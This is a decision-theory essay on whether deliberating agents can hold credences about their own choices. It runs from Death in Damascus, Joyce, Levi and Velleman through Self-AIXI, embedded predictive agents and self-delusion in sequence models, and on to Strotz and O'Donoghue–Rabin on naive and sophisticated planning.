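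U(left) = U(right) = 100 × C(left) + 10 × C(right)

If she is 80 per cent confident that she will take the left box, each box is worth $82 to her. Her option-credence affects both values equally, so Spohn could still say that it doesn't affect what she should do. Option-credences do affect what an agent should do in a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978.

### Death in Damascus

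A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted which city she will be in and written it in his appointment book. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she dies only if she is in the city he wrote down. Suppose survival is worth 10 and death 0, and Death's prediction is right 90 per cent of the time whichever city she chooses.

She is inclined to stay, with a credence of 0.8 that she will. Her credence that Death will be in Damascus is then

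0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

so Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus only 2.6. She should apparently flee. But as she leans towards Aleppo, she gets evidence that Death has predicted Aleppo. If she became 80 per cent confident of fleeing, the two values would change places and she would want to stay.

An evidential theorist doesn't need a credence about which city she will choose, because Death is 90 per cent likely to be wherever she goes, so each city is worth 1. A causal theorist needs a credence about where Death will actually be, which she can't work out from Death's accuracy alone.

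In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms treated deliberation as repeated revision of option-credences. The agent calculates the expected utility of each option from its present credences, raises its credence in the options that look better than its present mixture of inclinations, and calculates again. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the rule for two options so that the change in credence is proportional to the difference between their expected utilities. If *p* is the traveller's credence that she will stay, Aleppo is worth 1 + 8*p* and Damascus 9 − 8*p*, a difference of 16*p* − 8. Suppose she lowers *p* by one fortieth of this difference at each round:

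| Round | Credence that she will stay | Credence that Death will be in Damascus | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.740 | 7.40 | 2.60 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 6.44 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.586 | 5.86 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.552 | 5.52 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 5.01 | 4.99 |

Her credence settles at 0.5, where both cities are worth 5 and she has no reason to revise it. She would reach the same point if she had started 80 per cent confident of fleeing. The steps have to be small, because if she moved by an eighth of the difference each time, she would jump from 0.8 to 0.2 and back for ever.

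Rabinowicz thinks this kind of feedback could explain why people waver in such cases. Spohn could again reply that the explanation belongs to a theory of how deliberation proceeds.

Defenders of the model also disagree about what the traveller has achieved when her credence reaches 0.5. She has to be in one city or the other tomorrow. On Skyrms's view, as Khan describes it, she is undecided. On Joyce's, she can act on her credences if she has a chance device that will pick a city with those probabilities, here a coin. In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius regards this kind of instability as a real problem for causal decision theory and develops "deliberational decision theory" to escape it. Hájek explains that in this theory, ending deliberation with a credence of 0.5 in each option counts as a decision, a "mixed" one. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer objects that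 in many such cases the proposal relies on wrongly calculated expected utilities, and tentatively prefers Joyce's version.

The result also depends on what the agent is supposed to learn by deliberating. In Simon Huttegger's alternative model for evidential theorists, the agent gradually comes to know its own beliefs and desires, and once it knows them, its choice is no longer further evidence about what anyone predicted. Khan applies this model to a version of the problem in which fleeing lowers the traveller's utility by 1. If she starts by thinking Death equally reliable about both cities, and her credences about where he is given each choice move towards each other at the same rate, she ends up certain that she will stay. Under Skyrms's rule, with Death 90 per cent accurate and the same penalty for fleeing, her final credence that she will stay would be about 0.56.

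Both models are mathematical and aren't evidence about how people deliberate. Ellery Eells suggested that an agent under time pressure might act before its credences had settled, but Huttegger objected that we can't infer from an agent's preferences whether it will hurry. Skyrms's model does show that an agent can have option-credences, use them and revise them without contradicting itself.

### Joyce on causes and reasons

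Joyce claims that a deliberating agent must have beliefs about what it will do, which is more than Skyrms needs. He holds that these beliefs help to bring the act about but never count as reasons for it. He set out this view in his 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price (2019) quote at length in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*.

He separates an act from the decision to perform it. The traveller regards fleeing as up to her only if she believes that deciding to flee would cause her to flee and deciding to stay would cause her to stay. As she deliberates, her confidence that she will decide to flee rises and falls with how good fleeing looks. When she becomes certain that she will decide to flee, she has decided, and that certainty is one of the causes of her fleeing. An explanation of why she fled therefore has to mention this belief, while a justification mentions only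 what she expected to happen in each city.

Although her confidence follows her preferences, Joyce argues that it isn't wishful thinking, because such beliefs are self-fulfilling. Under the right conditions, being confident that she will decide to flee makes it true that she will, so the belief supplies its own evidence. He takes this idea from Velleman. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, adds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts, and can create evidence that outweighs earlier correlations. The resulting principle, which he calls evidential autonomy, is that a rational agent may ignore, while deliberating, any evidence it has about what it is likely to do. The principle doesn't cover the results of future deliberations, so the robot at the fork can't use it to dismiss its record at the dock.

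Joyce agrees with Spohn that the probabilities of acts have no explanatory role themselves, and calls them "a kind of epiphenomena". He keeps them because the agent's beliefs about its decisions do have one, and because the agent believes its acts will follow its decisions. Liu and Price point out a gap in one part of this argument. The traveller could be certain that she will flee *if* she decides to, without having any credence about whether she will decide to, provided that conditional credences are basic. Joyce's case therefore depends on his account of how deliberation works.

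Joyce also says that an act's probability should play no part in calculating the expected utility of any act. Death in Damascus suggests that this is too broad. The traveller's 0.8 credence that she will stay gives her a 0.74 credence that Death will be there, which affects the expected utility of both cities. She treats her inclination to stay as evidence about Death's location, and so as a reason to leave, rather than as a reason to stay. Joyce can keep his rule about reasons and allow that an option-credence may be evidence about something else that matters.

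### How far Joyce and Levi agree

Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi differ mainly in how they use words. When Levi denies that a deliberating agent can predict its act, they take him to mean a prediction based on ordinary evidence, which Joyce allows the agent to set aside. When Joyce says that the agent must predict its act, he means that it forms an intention, part of which he counts as a belief. Levi doesn't deny that agents form intentions.

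This works well if the traveller's 0.8 only expresses how far she leans towards staying. Liu and Price allow credences of that kind, and Joyce needs only that kind. It works less well for Levi, because his betting argument applies to any unconditional credence about an option, whatever its source. If the argument succeeds, the traveller can't have the 0.8, so she can't have the 0.74 or calculate that Aleppo is worth 7.4, all of which Joyce allows. Liu and Price have therefore reconciled Joyce with a more moderate thesis than Levi's.

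Joyce also disagrees with Liu and Price about evidence. He says that a deliberating agent *need not* fit its beliefs about its act to its past record. Liu and Price think this is too weak, because transparency would stop the agent from consulting the record at all. They also ask Joyce whether an agent may begin deliberating with a credence based on its record. In Death in Damascus the answer hardly matters, since small revisions lead to 0.5 from any starting point.

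The traveller's starting credence can determine where she goes if a friend takes Death's place. Suppose the friend has already set out for the city where he predicted she would be, he is right 90 per cent of the time, and meeting him is worth 10. If she starts with a credence of 0.8 that she will stay in Damascus, he is there with probability 0.74, so staying is worth 7.4 and going to Aleppo is worth 2.6. As she revises her credence to reflect these values, she grows more confident that she will stay, until she is certain. If she starts at 0.2, the same rule makes her certain that she will go to Aleppo.

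Suppose she has stayed in Damascus on eight of ten similar occasions. Hájek would let her start with a credence of 0.8 based on that record, and Joyce would let her use it or ignore it. Liu and Price would not let her base a credence about her present choice on it. They could say that she should use the record as evidence about her friend, who may have relied on it himself. If he relied on nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about where he is, and she can estimate his location without any credence about what she will do. But if he also noticed something about her that she can't see in herself, her choice is still evidence of where he went. In that case, by Rabinowicz's formula, any credence she has about where he is implies a credence about what she will do.

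## Deciding as a form of self-prediction

Levi and Hájek disagree about whether an agent can predict its act while it decides, but both treat deciding and predicting as separate activities. David Velleman holds that a decision is itself a special kind of prediction. Some theoretical designs for artificial agents also make self-prediction central to choice, and the proofs about them show what such an agent must assume about itself.

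### Beliefs that make themselves true

In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman argues that an intention is a belief that one will do something. The agent forms this belief because she wants it to be true, and she understands that having it will help make it true.

Velleman thinks a person's belief about what she will do can lead her to do it because people nearly always want to know what they are doing. He describes a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think why he is there and stops until he remembers. Likewise, a diner who expects to order red wine would be puzzled to hear herself ask for white, and her wish to avoid this puzzlement adds to her other reasons for ordering red.

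If the diner's friend guesses what she will order, "red" and "white" can't both be right. While the diner is deciding, however, either prediction would be correct if she adopted it, because she would then act on it. Her evidence permits her to believe either one, though not both. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. He thinks it explains why the future seems open to people as they deliberate, even if earlier causes already determine what they will do.

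Let *c* be an agent's credence that it will do a certain act, and let *f*(*c*) be the chance that it does the act when it has that credence. The credence is accurate if *f*(*c*) = *c*.

| Case | Chance of the act, given credence *c* | Accurate credences |
|---|---|---|
| Winning a lottery with a 30 per cent chance | 0.3 whatever *c* is | 0.3 |
| A diner who reliably does what she expects to do | 0.95 if *c* is above one half, 0.05 if below | 0.95 and 0.05 |
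| Bob, who does the opposite of what he hears he will do | 0 if *c* is above one half, 1 if below | none, unless he tosses a coin at 0.5 |
| A machine that acts at random, with *c* as the odds | *c* | all of them |

A lottery player's evidence determines how confident she should be that she will win. A diner choosing between two wines will order whichever one she expects to order, so her evidence allows either prediction, and she can choose between them by asking which wine she would rather have. Velleman's theory fits only agents like the diner. A marathon runner who keeps 30 per cent of her resolutions can't make it true that she will train just by expecting to. If her chance of training is 0.3 even when she is sure she will train, her certainty is mistaken.

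Paul Grice had already raised a difficulty for theories of this kind in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). If the diner believes she will order red because she wants to, she seems guilty of wishful thinking. Velleman replies that such a belief makes itself true and so supplies its own evidence, an answer Joyce took from him. Velleman adds that we tell people to wait for evidence because beliefs formed without it are usually false, but the diner's belief is true. Rae Langton objects in *Intention as Faith* (2004) that this evidence comes too late, because the diner has none when she adopts the belief. That seems correct, but it is a serious fault only if a belief needs prior evidence even when something else assures its truth.

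### The man making ten carbon copies

The best-known objection comes from Donald Davidson's essay *Intending* (1978). Davidson imagines a man writing on a stack of sheets with carbon paper between them, pressing hard to make ten legible copies at once. The man doubts that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies turn out legible, he has made them intentionally. He therefore seems to have intended to make ten copies without believing that he would.

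Velleman answers that the word "intention" covers both goals and settled plans. Making ten copies is the man's goal, but he has settled only that he will press hard, and he does believe that he will. Kieran Setiya similarly replies that anyone who acts intentionally must be doing *something* that he believes he is doing, and the man believes he is pressing on the paper. Michael Thompson points out that a man who can check the bottom sheet and try again may know that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt fails, though this reply doesn't help if the man has only one try.

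The first two replies split the man's prediction in two. Suppose he is 95 per cent confident that he will press hard, and thinks that pressing hard has a 60 per cent chance of marking all ten sheets. His credence that he will make ten copies this way is then 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Deciding to press hard raised the first number but not the second, which depends on the paper. This preserves Velleman's account for acts directly under the agent's control, but it requires admitting that people often call something an intention when it isn't a belief. It doesn't resolve the marathon runner's case, because her doubts are about her own conduct.

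### An agent that plans one step and predicts the rest

AIXI is a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It starts with a probability for every environment that a computer program could generate, revises these probabilities as it learns, and searches all its possible future actions for the best course. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces nearly all of this search with predictions of its own behaviour.

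In this theory a percept is an observation together with a reward, and a history *h* is everything the agent has done and perceived so far. At each step Self-AIXI does the following:

1. It has a probability for each environment it might be in. Averaging over them gives ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*), the probability of percept *e* if it takes action *a*.
2. It also has a probability for each policy it might be following. Averaging over those gives ζ(*a* | *h*), its forecast of its own action.
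3. For every action available now, it works out how much reward it can expect if it takes that action and afterwards behaves as ζ predicts.
4. It takes the action with the highest figure.
5. It updates the first set of probabilities on the new percept and the second on the action it took. If a policy gave that action a probability of 0.9 and the average over all policies was 0.6, the policy becomes one and a half times as probable.

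The value formula behind the third step has two parts:

Q(*h*, *a*) = Σ ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + γ V(*h*, *a*, *e*)]

V(*h*) = Σ ζ(*a* | *h*) × Q(*h*, *a*)

The first sum is over percepts and the second over actions. The reward contained in *e* is *r*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. AIXI's formula is the same except that V uses the highest Q at every later step, while Self-AIXI uses the average Q under ζ's predictions. The delivery robot made the same kind of calculation as Self-AIXI when it used its log to predict what it would do at the dock and then chose the better corridor.

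Self-AIXI reverses the order of events in Velleman's account, where the forecast causes the action. It chooses an action by comparing values, then updates its forecast based on that choice. The agent has option-credences, since ζ covers the current action as well as later ones, but it never treats a high probability of taking an action as a reason to take it. It uses these credences only to work out what an action would reveal about the policy it is following.

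An agent's decision can change when it treats its own action as evidence about which policy it is following. Suppose the robot at the fork thinks it is following one of two policies. Under the bold policy, it goes south with probability 0.9 and then presses on at the dock, which is worth 4. Under the careful policy, it goes south with probability 0.1 and then recharges, which is worth 8. The robot gives the bold policy a probability of 0.4 and the careful one 0.6. Going south is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4, which beats the 6 from going north. But going south would be evidence for the bold policy, raising its probability to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), or about 0.86. With that probability, going south is worth only about 4.6, so the robot should go north.

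One of Catt and colleagues' formulas omits this revision. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, think the omission is a mistake because it is inconsistent with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper. They point out that it would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of one-step causal decision theorist.

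### When Self-AIXI catches up with AIXI

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that, in every environment to which Self-AIXI gives some probability at the start,

E[V\*(*h*) − V_S(*h*)] → 0 as the history grows

Here V\* is the most reward that any policy could expect from that point on, and V_S is the reward that Self-AIXI can expect. Both values are based on the agent's beliefs about its environment, while E averages over the histories that Self-AIXI would produce in the true environment.

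The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian agent's forecasts of its own actions become accurate in the long run if its true policy is among those it considers. Self-AIXI always takes the action that looks best given its forecast. Once it predicts that it will do so, no single change of action can improve much on the behaviour it predicts. Catt and colleagues then show that such an agent is close to optimal over the whole future if it is "sensible off-policy".

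That condition concerns the difference in value between the best possible behaviour and the behaviour the agent predicts. On average, the difference after the worst action the agent could take must be less than 1/γ times the difference after the actions it does take. If γ is 0.9, it can be at most about 11 per cent larger.

The robot example shows why the theorem needs a condition like this. After an engineer removes its routine for suppressing stops, a robot that predicts itself as Self-AIXI does can keep valuing south at 5.2 and going north, as the running-average robot did, although it would now recharge at the dock. Its forecast that it will go north becomes more accurate, but it never gets evidence about what it would do at the dock. It keeps collecting 6 when it could have 8, because its own choices prevent it from correcting a false belief about itself. The difference in value is 8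 − 5.2 = 2.8 after going south and 0 after going north, so this robot is not sensible off-policy.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition in all but exotic cases. But the robot example needs only two corridors and a robot that expects to act badly, so the condition also excludes simple cases. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has yet proved that the condition holds for any combination of policies and environments. Catt and colleagues also compared a small practical version of Self-AIXI with a practical version of AIXI. Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in the other two, which is encouraging but doesn't bear on the general theorem.

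The other assumption, that the agent's own policy is among those it considers, is hard to satisfy. Adding the policy to the list changes the agent's forecasts, which changes what it does, so the policy that should have been added is now a different one. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above a given number, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

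A reflective oracle can avoid contradiction by randomizing its answers. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more than 50 per cent likely to output 1, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle answers "yes" at random half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and neither answer is misleading. Using such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that includes every computable policy and Self-AIXI's own. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles with estimates that approach the right answers, though nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

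### Predicting oneself and one's surroundings together

Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about itself, which it updates only on its actions, and another about its environment, which it updates only on its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that combine the two. An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to whole "universes", each of which describes both how the agent will act and what it will perceive. It updates these probabilities on both its actions and its percepts, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

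Self-prediction matters when the world contains similar agents. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its copy each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues use an exact copy and find that the agent should cooperate, since it will then get the reward for mutual cooperation.

The same reasoning works with an imperfect copy. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent assigns probability 0.45 to universes in which both cooperate, 0.45 to those in which both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two mismatches. Whichever act the agent chooses, its twin then has a 90 per cent chance of matching it.

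| How the agent treats its own act | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about the twin | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 |
| As no evidence about the twin | 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 |

The top row is the evidential calculation, which favours cooperating whenever the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The bottom row is the causal calculation. A causal theorist notes that the twin's act doesn't depend on the agent's, and that defecting has the higher payoff whatever the twin does.

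Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule because it lets agents cooperate where causal reasoners would not, and because it suits today's AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of interventions. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks defecting is rational, and the second is only about convenience. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that similar agents are common, because organisms share genes and developers build many AI systems from one model. A world of similar agents is also simpler to describe, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will expect to meet agents like itself. Causal theorists can accept these claims about similarity and still think defecting is rational.

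An embedded agent doesn't have to use predictions of its own later actions. One version searches for the best policy and ignores its self-model, although it still treats its actions as evidence about the world. Another version, like Self-AIXI, looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model to predict its later actions. This version behaves exactly like Self-AIXI if its initial beliefs about itself are independent of its initial beliefs about its surroundings.

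The first version also requires the agent to give every history a probability above zero, which Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". Otherwise, the agent couldn't calculate what would follow from an action it was certain not to take. The requirement resembles Levi's weak thesis, although Levi allows an option with probability zero to remain open.

As with Self-AIXI, the agent's predictions become accurate if the true universe is among those it considers, but this is guaranteed only for the history that occurs. An agent that always cooperates with its twin learns whether cooperating brings 2.7, but never tests its estimate of 1.4 for defecting.

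### Models that take their own actions as evidence

A language model is a kind of sequence model, which gives a probability to each possible next item in a sequence. These probabilities can forecast what a human writer will put next. A program can also use them to act, by drawing the next item at random according to the probabilities. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 will then go left 70 per cent of the time, so the figure is accurate about the model's own behaviour. Any other figure would also have been accurate, because the program acts on whatever probability the model gives. The last row of the first table describes this machine. If the program always takes the most probable item instead, the model goes left every time, and 0.7 is no longer accurate. In both cases, 0.7 does not measure how good it would be to go left.

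Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe what goes wrong when a model built to predict someone else's actions starts to act. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

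The model works well as a forecaster. If the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

The error lies in using P(*O* | *A*), the probability of outcome *O* given that one *observes* action *A*, where the model needed P(*O* | do(*A*)), the probability of *O* if one *makes* *A* happen. Let θ be the box with the prize. Then

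P(prize | *A* = 1) = Σ P(prize | θ, *A* = 1) × P(θ | *A* = 1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

P(prize | do(*A* = 1)) = Σ P(prize | θ, *A* = 1) × P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The two sums differ only in the probability they give to θ. The expert's choice carried information about where the prize was because it depended on θ. The model should keep its original probabilities, since its own choice doesn't depend on θ.

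Ortega and colleagues call such mistakes self-delusions. They imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu and then takes its own statement as evidence that they are. A language model could make the same mistake after writing "the file is saved" because an expert would have written it at that point. They propose that a model should learn from what it observes and from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it acted. Applying this rule requires knowing what causes what. The mistake also disappears if the model can see everything that guided the expert, because its own action then gives it no further information.

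### A joint model that fails to learn

An agent that predicts its actions and percepts together can fail for reasons other than hidden knowledge. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study joint AIXI, which treats its whole history of actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns to predict its percepts reliably, even in an almost trivial environment where each percept is a copy of the action just before it.

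The failure arises because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of the programs it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter have no guarantee about the actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. No computer program could generate the sequences that defeat the agent, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one when choosing its own actions.

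They also find that rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next item to add up to one lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Without rescaling, the probabilities add up to less than one because some of the programs it considers stop without producing any further output. Whether the rescaled agent can also learn environments that involve chance remains open. An agent with access to a reflective oracle avoids the original difficulty because it can include itself among its hypotheses, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

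### Whether the two approaches conflict

Meulemans and colleagues say an agent should treat its actions as evidence about the world, while Ortega and colleagues say it should not. Self-AIXI follows Ortega's rule with respect to its environment, because its actions change only its beliefs about itself. It therefore wouldn't treat its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate.

In the prize-or-frog case, conditioning and intervening conflict less than they seem to. The model went wrong because its probabilities described an expert who knew more than it did. An embedded agent might begin with the same mistake, but half the boxes it opened would contain frogs, and each frog would be evidence against the hypothesis that its choices track the prize. If it also considered the hypothesis that it chooses blindly, it would come to believe that hypothesis, and P(prize | *A*) would fall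 to one half. Conditioning and intervening would then give the same answer. Ortega's remedy works from the first choice but requires knowing the causal structure, while the embedded agent has to learn from its errors.

Evidential and causal theorists do disagree about the twins. In the prize case, the common cause is the prize's location, and in the twin case it is the shared program. Once the model takes over from the expert, the prize's location no longer influences which box the model opens. The shared program, however, still influences both players while the agent deliberates about its twin. Over a thousand games with a 90 per cent match, agents that cooperate will average about 2.7 and those that defect about 1.4, so the evidential figures are correct as forecasts. A causal theorist can accept this and reply that how well cooperators do is not the same as what an agent would gain by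 cooperating.

Even an evidential theorist can use the 90 per cent figure only if it describes agents that decide as this one does. Suppose the figure comes from pairs of programs that acted out of habit, while this agent acts on a calculation that its twin may not make. The agent is then relying on a record of other agents' choices, as the model did with the boxes.

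## Why later choices can still be predicted

The best arguments for the crowding-out thesis apply only to the choice an agent is making now. The philosopher Stephen White explains why in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2021), using the example of someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and thinks she will probably stay there. If she treats this forecast as a reason to get up and it persuades her, she no longer thinks she will probably stay in bed, so she no longer has that reason. The forecast can't be a reason to stay in bed either, because she thinks it is up to her whether it comes true.

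Now suppose she is deciding whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day. A kind call would be best, but judging by past calls, she would probably say something cruel to her mother. If she decides to send an email instead, it will still be true that she would probably have been cruel on the phone, so she can base her decision on that prediction.

### Control over the act

Levi counts an act as one of an agent's options only if the agent is sure that choosing the act now would bring it about. When the agent lacks this control, it may have a credence about what it will do and bet on the act as it would on any other event. Unless the agent is prone to wishful thinking, its preferences about the act won't affect how much it will pay for the bet.

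The same act can fall on either side of this boundary at different times. Levi makes this point in defending Leonard Savage's decision theory, which assigns probabilities to states of the world but not to acts. The same statement can describe an act in one decision problem and a state in another. When the robot is at the fork, pressing on from the dock is part of the state of the world, like the condition of its battery, but at the dock it is one of the robot's options.

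The thesis allows an agent to predict its later choices, but not every later act, because it may be choosing some of those acts now. In the bed and breakfast example, the proprietor can't charge the guest for tomorrow's toast, because he has only predicted that he will order it. Liu and Price add that if she wants to charge him, she must change the house rules so that guests order a day ahead. He would then be deciding today about tomorrow's toast, and asking whether he *expects* to order it would be as odd as asking whether he expects to order today's.

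Hájek objects that several arguments for the thesis would apply to later choices too. Jennie Louise, for example, considers the argument that deliberating presupposes that one is an agent, while predicting presupposes that one is an object pushed about by outside causes. If that were right, nobody could consistently predict what they, or anyone else, will have for dinner next Tuesday. Spohn doesn't mention deliberation in his betting argument. A defender of the thesis who wants to allow predictions of later choices needs a narrower argument, such as one based on transparency, which Liu and Price confine to the agent's present point of view.

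### Strategies and single steps

Decision theorists often draw a problem like the robot's as a tree that branches wherever the agent has to choose. A strategy specifies a choice at every branching point. The robot has three strategies: go north (worth 6), go south and press on (4), or go south and recharge (8). Many theorists assume that working through the tree one choice at a time is equivalent to choosing a whole strategy at the start.

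Levi holds that the crowding-out thesis rules this out. His 2007 paper states the inference without spelling it out, but his account of options suggests how it goes:

1. If the three strategies are the robot's options, it already controls at the fork what it will do at the dock.
2. By the strong thesis, it then has no credences about which strategy it will carry out, and its log is of no use to it. It picks the best strategy and goes south.
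3. If the robot chooses step by step, its only options at the fork are north and south. It doesn't yet control what it will do at the dock, so it can use the log to predict it.
4. South is then worth 5.2, as before, so it goes north.

The two procedures give different answers because they make different assumptions about what the robot can decide at the fork. "Go south and recharge" is an option there only if the robot is certain that choosing it now will lead it to recharge, and it can't be certain after pressing on in seven of its last ten trips. White similarly holds that completing a course of action may be up to an agent, because it depends only on what the agent wills at each stage, even though no decision today can guarantee the later stages.

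Levi uses the result against the economist Peter Hammond, who argued that if the two procedures are equivalent, a rational agent must be able to rank all its options. Levi rejects the equivalence because he thinks conflicting values or indeterminate probabilities can leave a rational agent without a complete ranking. But one can reject it without accepting the crowding-out thesis. An agent with option-credences would also value going south at 5.2 when reasoning step by step, and the best strategy at 8. The values differ because the robot does not control its later choice. If it were certain to recharge, it would go south under both procedures.

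### When tonight's choice reveals next week's

As Hájek's pizza case showed, the strong thesis also rules out having a credence about a later choice if the agent expects that choice to match the current one. This holds even when the connection is imperfect. The guest's choice of toast today is surely some evidence about his choice tomorrow. Suppose he is 80 per cent likely to order toast tomorrow if he has it today, and 60 per cent likely if he doesn't. By Rabinowicz's formula, a credence of 0.7 that he will order it tomorrow implies a credence of (0.7 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.5 that he will have it today. Strictly, he can't give the proprietor a figure for tomorrow while he is still deciding about today. Liu and Price could accept this, since they regard such gaps as a normal effect of unfinished thinking.

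He can still tell her that, whatever he decides today, his chance of ordering toast tomorrow is between 60 and 80 per cent, because this implies nothing about today's choice. The range narrows as the connection between the two choices weakens, and becomes a single figure when there is no connection. In the pizza case, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, which is useless. How much the ban limits an agent's predictions about its later choices therefore depends on how much its current choice reveals about them. For people with strong habits, the current choice could reveal a great deal.

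### Plans the planner will not follow

So far, the argument shows only that an agent may predict its later choices. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) argued that a rational agent often has to take them into account. He imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and who gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. This person will generally stray from the plan that looks best to him today, even if his circumstances and tastes develop exactly as he expected.

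This happens because distances in time change as the dates approach. Suppose a woman gives the current year full weight and every later year half weight. In 1956 she weighs 1957 and 1958 equally. When 1957 arrives it counts twice as much as 1958, so she wants to spend more of her money in it than she had planned. If each year instead had nine tenths of the weight of the year before, 1958 would count nine tenths as much as 1957 whether she judged from 1956 or from 1957, and she would keep to her plan. Strotz proves that this is the only kind of discounting under which plans always survive reconsideration. For a date *t* years away, the weight must have the form

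λ(*t*) = *k*^*t*

where *k* is a constant.

Strotz calls someone who doesn't notice the problem a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it may precommit by removing or penalising the options he expects to misuse. Otherwise he can follow Strotz's "strategy of consistent planning" and choose the best plan among those he will carry out. On this account, a person's future disobedience limits his plans just as his budget does.

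### One report and four Saturdays

Economists now call people who overlook this problem naive and people who foresee it sophisticated. A naive chooser wrongly assumes it will follow its present plan, while a sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and adapts to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), compare the two in a model where a person must do something exactly once. On each date she can only do it or wait, and can't commit herself to a later date. In their examples, her utility as judged at date *t* is

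U = *u*(*t*) + β × [*u*(*t* + 1) + *u*(*t* + 2) + …]

Here *u*(*t*) is what she enjoys or suffers at date *t*, and β is the weight she gives to everything later. They set β at one half.

In one example, she has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film at the local cinema. The films get better each week, so the value she gives up by writing is 3, 5, 8 or 13, depending on the Saturday. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Someone without a bias towards the present would write it on the first Saturday.

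| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Naive chooser's expected cost of waiting | Sophisticated chooser's expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (will write on 2): waits | 2.5 (will write on 2): waits |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (will write on 3): waits | 6.5 (will write on 4): writes |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will write on 4): waits | 6.5 (will write on 4): would wait |
| 4 | 13 | has to write | would have to write |

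The sophisticated chooser works backwards. She sees that on the third Saturday she would wait, because 8 is more than half of 13. If she put off the report on the second Saturday, she would therefore miss the best film, which she values at 6.5 at that point, so she will write the report that day. Knowing this, she can safely see the first film. The naive chooser also waits on the first Saturday, because she expects to write the report on the second. On the second Saturday, she postpones it to the third, and she eventually misses the film worth 13.

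The sophisticated chooser needs only predictions that the crowding-out thesis allows. Each Saturday she asks when she would write the report *if* she waited, and compares that with writing it now. O'Donoghue and Rabin's rule doesn't include a probability that she will write it today. Her most useful prediction is about what she would do on the third Saturday, a choice she never faces because she has written the report by then.

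The example gives a strong reason to predict later choices, but the naive chooser in it doesn't learn from her mistakes. Her forecast on the first Saturday is wrong, yet on the second she is just as sure she will write the report a week later. A real person might start to doubt her forecasts by then. O'Donoghue and Rabin think people are partly naive and partly sophisticated, and they chose the two extremes to make the logic clear.

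### When accurate prediction does harm

If the pleasure comes first, sophistication can lead to a worse outcome. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example, the same person has a coupon for one film and can't afford another. The films are now worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her on the day she sees them, and using the coupon costs her nothing. Someone without a present bias would wait for the last film.

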